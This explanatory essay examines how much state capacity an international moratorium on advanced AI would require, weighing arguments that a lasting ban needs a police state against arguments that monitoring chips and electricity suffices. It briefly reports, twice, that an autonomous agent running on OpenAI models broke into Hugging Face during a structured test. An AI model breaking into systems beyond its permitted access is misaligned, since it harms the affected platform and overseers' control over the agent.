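# State capacity needed to enforce international moratoria on emerging technologies

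## What a technology moratorium is and what enforcing one asks of a state

A technology moratorium is a temporary or open-ended halt to developing or using a technology. Governments have imposed moratoria on ozone-depleting chemicals, human cloning, atmospheric nuclear tests and some experiments on dangerous viruses. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators now want one for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). To enforce a moratorium, a state has to know who could carry out the prohibited activity, detect when they do, and make them stop.

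The state capacity needed to enforce a moratorium varies enormously. Officials trying to stop production of a chemical that twenty factories make need the factories' addresses, their sales records and the right to enter. Stopping a drug that anyone can grow in a spare room takes police, informers, search warrants and courts, and even then the drug usually stays on sale. Writers disagree about which of these cases an international moratorium on a new technology, especially advanced AI, would resemble. Some think a lasting moratorium would need something close to a worldwide police state. Others hold that governments could watch a few scarce inputs and leave everyone else alone. A third view is that the answer depends mostly on how badly people want the technology and what it takes to make it.

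### Kinds of moratorium

Researchers can agree among themselves to stop, but the only penalty for cheating is the contempt of colleagues. A funding body can refuse to pay for the work, which binds only those who take its money. A national law applies to everyone in the country and is backed by fines or prison, but it does not apply beyond the border. A treaty binds governments, which must each pass and enforce laws at home. Treaty secretariats do not arrest violators, so an international moratorium still depends on what national officials can do.

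The recombinant-DNA pause of 1974 began as an agreement among researchers. Biologists had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories had no power to compel anyone. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed that most of the work could restart under safety precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned that approach into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

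The pause lasted about seven months before a funding condition replaced it. It needed almost no state capacity, but the circumstances were favorable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their members mostly knew each other, and they expected rules soon. The NIH had no inspectors in laboratories to catch violations of the guidelines that followed. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a loop of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

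Limits on nuclear testing began as a temporary halt and later became a treaty with no end date. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. In 1963 the three signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It does not ban underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory. The negotiators banned the tests they could check without inspectors. An explosion in the air, for example, scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect far outside the tester's borders. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

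Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides moratoria into those that governments or researchers soon lift and those that become indefinite bans. He puts the 2014 American pause on funding for some gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties) in the first group, and the bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing (changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that pass to descendants) in the second. The division is useful, but his account of the nuclear test ban leaves out the break in 1961. The informal halt on testing failed that year, and only a treaty restored it.

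It is hard to predict which group a moratorium will fall into. Barnett gives the example of Germany, which ordered a three-month nuclear-power moratorium in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and ended up phasing out nuclear power altogether. The difference seems to depend partly on whether anyone can say what would end the halt. The biologists at Asilomar could name precautions that would satisfy them, but Barnett doubts that AI developers could meet a demand for proof of safety in six months, or even in decades.

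### State capacity

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. It includes staff, money, information, legal powers and reach into society. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) divides it into the capacity to raise revenue, to coerce and to administer. A country can be strong in one and weak in another, as with the many governments that have large armies but cannot keep a reliable register of companies.

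The sociologist Michael Mann's 1984 distinction between despotic and infrastructural power matters more here. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A premodern emperor had great despotic power, since he could have any courtier killed, but little infrastructural power, since he could hardly know what a village three weeks' ride away was growing. A modern democracy is roughly the reverse. It cannot jail a critic at will, but it can withhold income tax from nearly every worker's pay.

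How much state a ban would need is therefore two questions, one about infrastructural power and one about despotic power. A ban may need more infrastructural power (better registers, more inspectors, faster customs data) without any increase in despotic power. People who fear a police state fear despotic power itself, or they fear that infrastructure officials build for one purpose will later serve a ruler who does not negotiate. Mann's distinction does not rule out either danger, but it shows that the number of inspectors is poor evidence for or against them.

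### Five measures

Five measures make it possible to compare one ban with another.

| Measure | What it counts | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties watched | Firms, sites or people that officials must keep track of | A dozen factories | Anyone with a computer |
| Permanent staff and budget | Posts and money that the ban needs every year | One small office | A new national inspectorate |
| Legal powers | What officials may demand, enter, seize or punish | Licences and sales reports | Surprise searches, prison |
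| Reach into private life | How far officials look into homes, messages and personal purchases | Not at all | Routine surveillance |
| Duration | How long the effort must last | Until a substitute takes over | No foreseeable end |

Narrow monitoring is enforcement by watching only a small, known set of firms, sites or materials. It scores low on the first four measures. It usually depends on a control point, which is a scarce input, site or firm that the banned activity must use, so the state can enforce the ban by watching that point alone. Broad state expansion is enforcement that needs large new agencies, or powers to watch and search the general population.

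Duration varies independently of the other four. In a hypothetical case, governments ban a pigment that poisons groundwater. Only four factories can make it, because it needs a special furnace that a single company sells. An office of twelve people reads the company's sales records and inspects the factories twice a year under ordinary factory-inspection law, without ever contacting households. But the recipe is public, the pigment is better than anything else on the market, and demand never goes away, so the office must stay open for sixty years. That comes to 720 years of staff time, compared with 600 for an emergency programme with 300 staff that finished in two years.

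The length of the effort is also a danger because the technology can change. Suppose that in year 25 somebody works out how to make the pigment in a kitchen oven. The governments would lose their control point and would have to either give up the ban or start inspecting kitchens. A low score today on the first four measures therefore reflects only today's technology, and anyone who relies on it for a permanent ban has to explain why the technology won't change.

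### What enforcers have to do

Any enforcement system has to collect the parties' declarations, find what they have not declared, and respond to breaches. The first two tasks are part of verification, the collection of evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. Responding to a breach is often harder than verification.

Declarations are easy to handle. Firms report their activity, and officials compare the reports with sales records and visit a sample of sites. If inspectors visit a random fifth of the registered sites every year, and a visit always exposes a violation, then a violator has a 33 percent chance of lasting five years undetected (0.8 multiplied by itself five times) and an 11 percent chance of lasting ten. But these inspections will never reach a secret factory, however many registered sites are visited. To find one, officials need some other trace, such as missing raw material,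 an odd electricity bill, an employee who talks, or debris in the air, as with nuclear tests. If the activity leaves no trace outside the room where it happens, officials have to search the room itself. The need for such searches creates most of the pressure towards broad state expansion.

Someone must then act on what the inspectors find. Within a country, the response is fines, closure or prosecution. No authority stands above the countries in an agreement, so the response to a country's violation depends on what the other governments are willing to do, such as impose trade sanctions or leave the agreement themselves. Even excellent verification will not keep a ban from failing if there is no credible response to violations.

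### What there would be to control in AI

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers, called model weights. Developers begin with random weights and feed in text, images and other data. The model predicts the next piece of data, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this across trillions of words, then run further rounds that reward answers which people or automatic checks judge to be good. Training and running a model both consist of arithmetic done on specialised chips and counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The computing power used for either is called compute. It is often measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model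 on suitable hardware, and making a copy costs almost nothing.

Proposals for AI treaties often include a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which an agreement forbids training or requires monitoring. The level of the threshold affects how easily a state can detect violations. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that. At the practical rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, in a building that draws as much power as a town. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 320 for the same period, which fit in one room. Looking for very large electricity users can therefore work at the higher threshold and fail at the lower one. A measure's enforcement breaking point is the threshold at which it stops working.

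Advanced AI is also general-purpose software, meaning software that has many lawful uses besides the one a government wants to ban, runs on ordinary computers and can be copied almost for free. Current frontier models only partly fit this definition because they need specialised hardware, and how long they will need it is one of the main points in dispute.

### The legal position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has bound itself to halt or cap the development of advanced AI. The most prominent American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026), the one-page text calls for each company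 to place controls on its own models, maintain a safety team, undergo checks by outside auditors, and have a board committee ensure that problems are fixed.

The wording commits the companies to very little. They "believe" each company "should" adopt these four layers of control. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a veteran of the US committee that screens foreign investment, points out that a government lawyer would strike both words from a real agreement, because nobody could show that a signer had broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards.

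The administration has since added deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies are late, but there is still no public inspector, no penalty and no search for what the companies leave out.

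In September, the White House announced that the United States and China would begin regular discussions on AI by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the contents as an exchange of methods for testing models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

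Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of their content or timing. An alert channel and shared testing methods could one day help verification, but there is currently no limit to verify.

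The binding measures stop short of a moratorium. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) lists these rules among the new sources of friction between the US and China. They tighten existing limits on chip sales by covering Chinese organisations that rent computing power in data centres abroad. The US is using chips as a control point to decide who gets compute, but an American company may still train whatever it likes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does bind developers, and singles out general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It requires developers to assess, report and secure such models but does not limit the models' size.

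The AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee in late November, is the closest thing in Congress to a power to stop AI. Under the bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system after a serious incident. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, where the operator offers them to others, earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. Very few firms would need monitoring. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $10 billion a year from a system would take in about $27 million a day, so even the higher fine might not outweigh the revenue from continuing to run it.

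Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The bill also has a gap, because it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured tests, according to Broadband Breakfast. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

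## The case that a lasting ban on AI would need a police state

Officials could enforce the AI Kill Switch Act by watching a few very large companies, but Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a lasting ban on advanced AI would need much broader enforcement. Barnett reasons that because the cost of building such systems keeps falling, more people would become able to break the ban, and each would have a strong reason to. Keeping the ban in place for more than a few decades, he argues, would plausibly require governments to build "a global police state".

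Barnett defines advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent thinking. He defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay such systems by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, and he gave such a pause a 10 to 50 percent chance of happening. He admits that his conclusion is uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate, and he does not accuse pause advocates of wanting a police state.

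He takes no firm view on brief pauses, except that they may not stay brief. Chips keep improving while training is halted, so developers could train much stronger models as soon as the halt ends. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), part of the same online debate, Nora Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause. A longer halt means a bigger jump when it ends, which gives governments more reason to extend it.

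### The gain from breaking the ban

Barnett first argues that countries would have an incentive to defect, because one that developed advanced AI while the others held back might within a decade become richer than the rest of the world combined. To get there, a country that now produces a quarter of world output would have to outgrow everyone else by about 12 percent a year, and one that produces 1 percent by about 58 percent. No large economy has sustained even the lower figure for a decade. Barnett relies on growth models in which AI substitutes for human workers and so expands the labour supply enormously. Nobody can test whether it would until such systems exist. But a government that doubted part of the forecast could still defect if it expected a useful lead and suspected its rivals of cheating.

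Barnett then compares AI with tax havens. Governments would collect more revenue if they all kept a high minimum tax on capital. But any one country can attract investors' money by undercutting the others, and havens have survived repeated attempts to close them. If governments cannot stop this undercutting, Barnett argues, they have less chance of suppressing AI, because a country that defected could expect to gain far more.

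The record on tax havens is more mixed than Barnett suggests. Without a world government, banks in over 100 countries now report foreigners' accounts to the account holders' own governments, and in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum tax for large multinationals. But the United States later won an exemption for its own multinationals, which is roughly what he would predict of a powerful state. The comparison is also weak because breaking an AI ban is harder than becoming a tax haven. A country can become a haven with a low tax rate and some lawyers, while training a frontier model today would take tens of thousands of chips, which very few countries can make.

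Barnett concludes that a long pause would probably require a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join. Some advocates of a pause accept that it could require force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A few powerful governments could make that grave threat together without ruling other countries. Barnett's step from "strong coordination" to "world government" is therefore a judgement about politics.

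### How quickly falling costs undo a ban

The next premise is that training a human-level system will eventually take little compute. Barnett uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate that the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 30 years of thinking (about a billion seconds) comes to 10^24 operations, so Barnett expects that developers will eventually be able to train such a system with about 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is empirical but very loose, because Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, which would put the training figure between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The calculation also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure of a newborn's brain.

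In 2023 Barnett put the price of 10^24 FLOP at around $1 million. That figure is dated, but later evidence suggests it was about right. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the price was about $1.7 million per 10^24 FLOP, not counting earlier experiments.

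The abilities that the money buys have changed more than the price. V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most of the tests for which both have published scores, although outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about six times as much compute. That supports Barnett's view that a given level of ability gets cheaper. Yet the largest known training runs have passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times his figure, without producing a system that can take over nearly all intellectual work, and nobody knows whether 10^24 FLOP will ever be enough to produce one.

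Barnett also considers an international ban on making computing hardware. If the ban raised the price of computing by 1000 percent, or 11-fold, the price would have to halve about 3.5 times (the base-2 logarithm of 11) to return to its earlier level. The price has halved every two to three years since 1945, so at that rate the return would take 7 to 10 years. A harsher ban would add little delay, because each further doubling of the price would take only one more halving, or two to three years, to undo.

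| Price rise caused by the ban | Halvings needed to undo it | Years if prices halve every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-fold | 3.5 | 7 | 10 | 21 |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 13 | 20 | 40 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

The weak point is the assumption that prices would keep falling at the old rate. Chipmakers achieved that rate while selling to a huge open market, and those sales paid for the next generation of factories. A ban severe enough to raise prices 11-fold would presumably cut sales, and inspectors might close some of the factories. The last column shows the effect if prices halved only every six years. Barnett says that progress "may" undo the ban in a decade. That caution is justified because no government has ever tried to stop hardware progress worldwide.

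Better algorithms would shorten the times in the table. Barnett cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved roughly every nine months, with wide uncertainty. At that pace, algorithms alone would offset the 11-fold price rise in about 2.6 years. If hardware prices also halved every 2.5 years, the rise would be offset in two years. Computer vision may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI. More recent estimates for language models appear in the later discussion of how long narrow control could last.

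### Policing ideas

Officials can find a chip factory because it is an enormous building full of rare machines. According to Barnett, algorithmic progress comes mostly from small experiments and from insights that researchers post online. To stop it, governments would need to monitor researchers worldwide and suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. His conclusion depends most on this step, because it requires governments to police people as well as factories.

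Small experiments can matter a great deal. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, after training their larger version on eight chips in three and a half days. But many tricks that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so the leading developers now test their ideas at considerable scale. They also publish much less about them. If the important experiments need thousands of chips, a limit on chips would also slow algorithmic progress, without anyone having to read researchers' messages. How much progress still comes from small experiments is an empirical question.

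Censorship would also face legal challenges. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* (2023) says there is a good, though untested, argument that the First Amendment gives American companies a right to train models on lawfully gathered data. It predicts that any moratorium would immediately end up in court.

Nuclear secrecy offers a partial precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even when no official has seen it. The United States did not become a police state as a result, but some of the information still got out. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and dropped the case after another publication printed much the same information. Democracies can slow the spread of dangerous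 ideas by ordinary legal means, but a ban that fails as soon as one idea gets out would need much stronger measures.

### Bostrom's argument for total surveillance

Barnett's picture of that stronger system comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Keeping the method secret would fail because other physicists would work it out, and so would confiscating the materials, because they are everywhere. Governments could then prevent explosions only by watching people closely enough to stop them before they act.

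Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop every small group from committing a crime, and no international body can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at a terrible cost to themselves. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

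How complete the surveillance must be depends on how easy the act is and how much damage it does. Suppose one person in a million, about 8,000 people worldwide, would attempt it. If police stop 99 percent of them, 80 succeed. If each destroyed a city, the result would be horrific, but civilisation might survive. If each could instead release a pathogen that kills billions, there would be a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeded even if police stopped 99.99 percent of them. Making the act harder reduces the number of attempts, but not always by enough. Bostrom thinks a small nuclear bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not endanger civilisation, while an equally difficult pathogen probably would.

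For the worst cases, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would check the recordings in real time, and officers who saw something suspicious could send the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, governments could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. They could not set up this system in an emergency, so they might have to build it before the dangerous technology appeared.

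It is less clear that AI belongs in this category. Bostrom mentions that AI might tempt powerful states to strike first. His remedy for that danger is an international authority able to inspect and restrain states, and he doubts that closer surveillance of citizens would help much. For less extreme dangers he also favours narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. Barnett's case for watching everyone depends on his premise that anyone could afford to train a dangerous model, in which case watching states would not be enough.

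Even then, a ban needs total surveillance only if a single violation would be ruinous. Bostrom points out that governments can tolerate some illegal polluters, because the harm from emissions builds up slowly and officials can punish offenders afterwards. A ban on AI could likewise survive some violations if an illegal model were weak, or if it took many of them to do serious damage. But a single violation would defeat the ban if one illegal system could seize power or make its owner richer than the rest of the world. Whether one system could do that is also an empirical question. The people who most want a ban tend to give the most alarming answer, which makes Barnett's objection harder for them to dismiss.

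Bostrom says that the danger is one reason to want both surveillance and world government, but warns that they could protect despots from rebellion or leave the world with a single government that nobody could replace. He does not say whether either would be good overall.

### The enforcer as a danger

Belrose weighs those risks and opposes a pause. She doubts that governments could ever establish an effective worldwide pause. Even if they could, she argues, the apparatus for enforcing it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself. She refers readers to Barnett for the reasoning, so her agreement is not independent support for his argument. One commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* objects that she criticizes a temporary halt by a few countries, while advocates want a stopgap on the way to stronger international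 regulation. That may answer some of her other criticisms, but an international regulator would also need enforcement powers.

A body that controlled only the world's compute raises similar worries. Supporters of such a body often compare chips with uranium. Apart from weapons, uranium's main use is generating electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without knowing what anyone does with the power. Chips have countless lawful uses, and critics of the comparison argue that no known technique can detect the dangerous uses while protecting all other users' privacy. Whoever ran the body could also deny computing power to political opponents, and might use that control to stay in office permanently.

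In Michael Mann's terms, the critics fear that infrastructural power would turn into despotic power. Governments have used technology controls for their own convenience before. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, recalls that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to protect its own ability to spy. This is evidence of abuse, but the abuse fell far short of permanent dictatorship. The danger from a compute authority would depend heavily on whether its officials could see only where the chips were or also what people ran on them.

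Barnett adds that the damage might outlast the ban. He points to eastern Germans, who vote for socialist politicians much more often than western Germans do, decades after reunification. This shows that a regime can shape political attitudes long after it ends, though it isn't evidence that eastern Germans want the secret police back.

He would still accept a global police state if the alternative were a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. In 2023 he thought the arguments for expecting one were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of behaviour he found missing, though the harm was nowhere near catastrophic. How much evidence should justify a police state is a question of values that data on chip prices can't settle.

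In the comments on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, one reader calls global totalitarianism "extremely unlikely" because people and governments would sooner drop the pause than live under such a regime. Barnett replies that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies and that governments have grown for two centuries. His figures show that autocracy is common, but they are little help in estimating the odds of a single worldwide one.

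### Whether any enforcement would be enough

Other sceptics expect that a moratorium would never get started. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. The Internet Governance Project replied that a working moratorium would need the cooperation of every government and every firm in the computer industry. In its view, the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union do not trust each other enough to stop, and none would be eager to let foreign inspectors examine its most advanced hardware and software. Even if inspectors caught a violation, nobody could force a large state to comply.

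On this view, better verification technology would not help much. The project once tried to set up a neutral international organisation to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and it learned that designing such a body is easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

This objection is about feasibility, whereas Barnett's is about tyranny. Barnett thinks that enough state power might sustain a ban, though with intolerable consequences, while the Internet Governance Project thinks that no amount would, because the governments that matter would never agree to one. If the United States and China opened their data centres to each other's inspectors next year, that would greatly weaken the feasibility objection but leave the worry about tyranny unchanged. If no ban can ever start, its supporters are wasting their time but not bringing about a world dictatorship.

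Some writers, including Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, hold both views. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2025) writes that some current proposals are infeasible, or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree, or both. The project's 2026 post adds that an effective pause would mean "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

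Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* treats AI as a general function of the world's computing system, so anyone who tries to control AI ends up controlling computing. It is consistent to hold that a ban will not work and that one that did would be oppressive. A ban could also fail and still be oppressive, if willing governments built the surveillance needed to enforce it at home while unwilling ones carried on training AI.

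Brookings argues that the US government lacks the people and technology to check compliance with a national moratorium, and would have to rely on companies and universities to certify themselves. It adds that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. More money and staff could fix some of this, though they would not fix mutual distrust between governments. The largest training runs would also be easier to detect than smaller ones, because they use so many chips and so much electricity.

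Past arms treaties offer evidence on whether rival states will admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for the 1963 test ban, but in 1987 they agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. They distrusted each other deeply both times, so distrust alone does not rule inspections out, although a missile base has fewer commercial secrets than an AI company's data centre. The history of the missile treaty better supports the project's other point, about compelling large states. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, spent years in dispute without finding a way to make Russia give it up, and left the treaty in 2019.

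## The case that controlling a few inputs is enough

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, thinks Barnett and Belrose expect too drastic an outcome. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), he argues that regulation has stopped progress in individual industries for about 50 years while the rest of society carried on much as before. Other writers reach a similar conclusion because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which governments could monitor without surveilling the public.

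### Industries that stalled

Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not build another nuclear power plant until 2023. By his account, this happened because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, then three years old, kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much to build. It did not take the nuclear war, economic collapse or police state that the person might have expected. The halt probably slowed American economic growth, but other industries kept advancing.

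Heninger's other examples vary in strength. Opposition from scientists and activists has held back research on geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) without any law against it. Regulators have nearly eliminated vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. No country has tested a bomb more powerful than the one the Soviet Union set off in 1961. But the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them, as Heninger acknowledges. That treaty had no inspectors, so the case shows that bans that rely on trust can fail.

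Heninger argues that technologies stay stalled because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. Such a cluster needs educated people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and when regulation destroys one, it typically doesn't reappear in another country. He mentions Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, whose researchers invented the transistor. Its research community broke up after an antitrust case split the company in the 1980s. But Bell Labs is also a counterexample, because William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left for California in the 1950s and started a firm there that helped create Silicon Valley.

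An AI cluster would not have to move abroad, because China already has one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that one country's regulations could not hold back AI for long.

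Heninger also argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing others from copying it. Once a technology exists, everyone knows that it works, and the designs and skills are available. Of the ten or so countries with nuclear weapons, he counts only the United States and France as having developed them independently. If advanced AI still needs an idea that nobody has had yet, stopping the leading laboratories could delay it for a long time. But if it only needs a bigger training run with known methods, developers elsewhere already know most of those methods and lack only the chips.

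He answers Barnett's point about better algorithms by arguing that progress would slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries. That is plausible, since companies currently pay for both the researchers and their experiments, but the slowdown depends on how much of the industry the ban closes. Companies that could still sell access to existing models would profit from making them cheaper to run, so they would keep paying people to work on that.

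Heninger accepts that AI differs from his other examples because researchers can work remotely, anyone can send a finished system abroad as software, and the economic rewards may be enormous. He answers that US law can be enforced abroad, as when Swiss police arrested football officials at the request of US prosecutors, and that most proposals regulate hardware anyway. He adds that politicians cannot know whether the promised wealth will arrive. This last answer is weaker now than it was in 2023, because the US government now considers AI important enough to restrict even China's remote access to chips.

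### What happened to American nuclear power

The American nuclear industry did stall, but more slowly than Heninger's opening suggests. He concedes in a footnote that his dates run from the start of construction at one plant to the end of construction at another. Dozens of reactors already under construction in 1978 opened over the next two decades. Nuclear power supplied about 20 percent of American electricity by the late 1980s and has stayed near that level, whereas the US Atomic Energy Commission had forecast in 1973 that it would reach 55.8 percent by 2000.

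Regulation was only part of the cause. Utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive. They could also sell the same electricity from a coal or gas plant instead. No law banned new reactors, and the two that eventually opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia went through the licensing process like any others, at enormous cost.

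American rules also did not stop other countries from building reactors. France, which began with a licensed American design, built most of its reactors after 1978, and China now has more than 50. Heninger claims that invention stopped, because countries building plants still use designs from before 1970, but his footnotes support only the narrower claim that the basic types of reactor are that old. Engineers have changed a good deal within those types. The Vogtle reactors, for example, can cool themselves for three days after an accident without outside power.

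The example is therefore good evidence that a democracy can hold back an industry for decades through an ordinary agency, but not that rival governments would keep a shared ban. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also fairly large, with about 2,800 staff and a budget of over $900 million in 2023 to oversee 93 power reactors and many smaller users of nuclear material. It has strong powers over companies and almost none over households. In Mann's terms, the United States built a lot of infrastructural power without much despotic power.

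### Many chips and a lot of electricity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, want a worldwide halt to AI development before anyone builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They answer the worry about tyranny in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add little to state power. If humanity stopped AI development today, they write, the ban "would not need to be particularly invasive".

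*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, each using about as much electricity as an American home. An H100 chip draws at most 700 watts, but servers and cooling roughly double that to 1,400 watts, close to the home's average of about 1,200. A site with 100,000 of these chips would need around 140 megawatts, which usually arrives on overhead lines that satellites can see.

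A government that hid a data centre inside a mountain would still have to supply it with power. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that 10,000 chips running on diesel generators would need about one tank truck of fuel a day. That is about right for the chips alone, but cooling would bring it closer to two. They conclude that states could probably find every relevant data centre as long as cutting-edge training takes more than 100,000 chips.

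They do not expect that condition to last by itself. If chips and algorithms keep improving, they say, people might do meaningful AI development on a laptop in perhaps ten years. They therefore want governments to stop the improvements too, by halting AI chip production and banning certain research publications and experiments. AI researchers would find such laws very invasive, though people who never work on AI might hardly notice them.

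In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make their most important concession, that it cannot. With enough time, researchers would find much more efficient methods, or somebody would get around the ban. They guess that holding AI at its current level permanently would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they would oppose a permanent halt even if it didn't. They want the ban to last long enough for biotechnology to make some people far more intelligent, and they hope those people could build superintelligence safely. That biotechnology does not exist yet, and nobody knows whether it would arrive before the ban failed.

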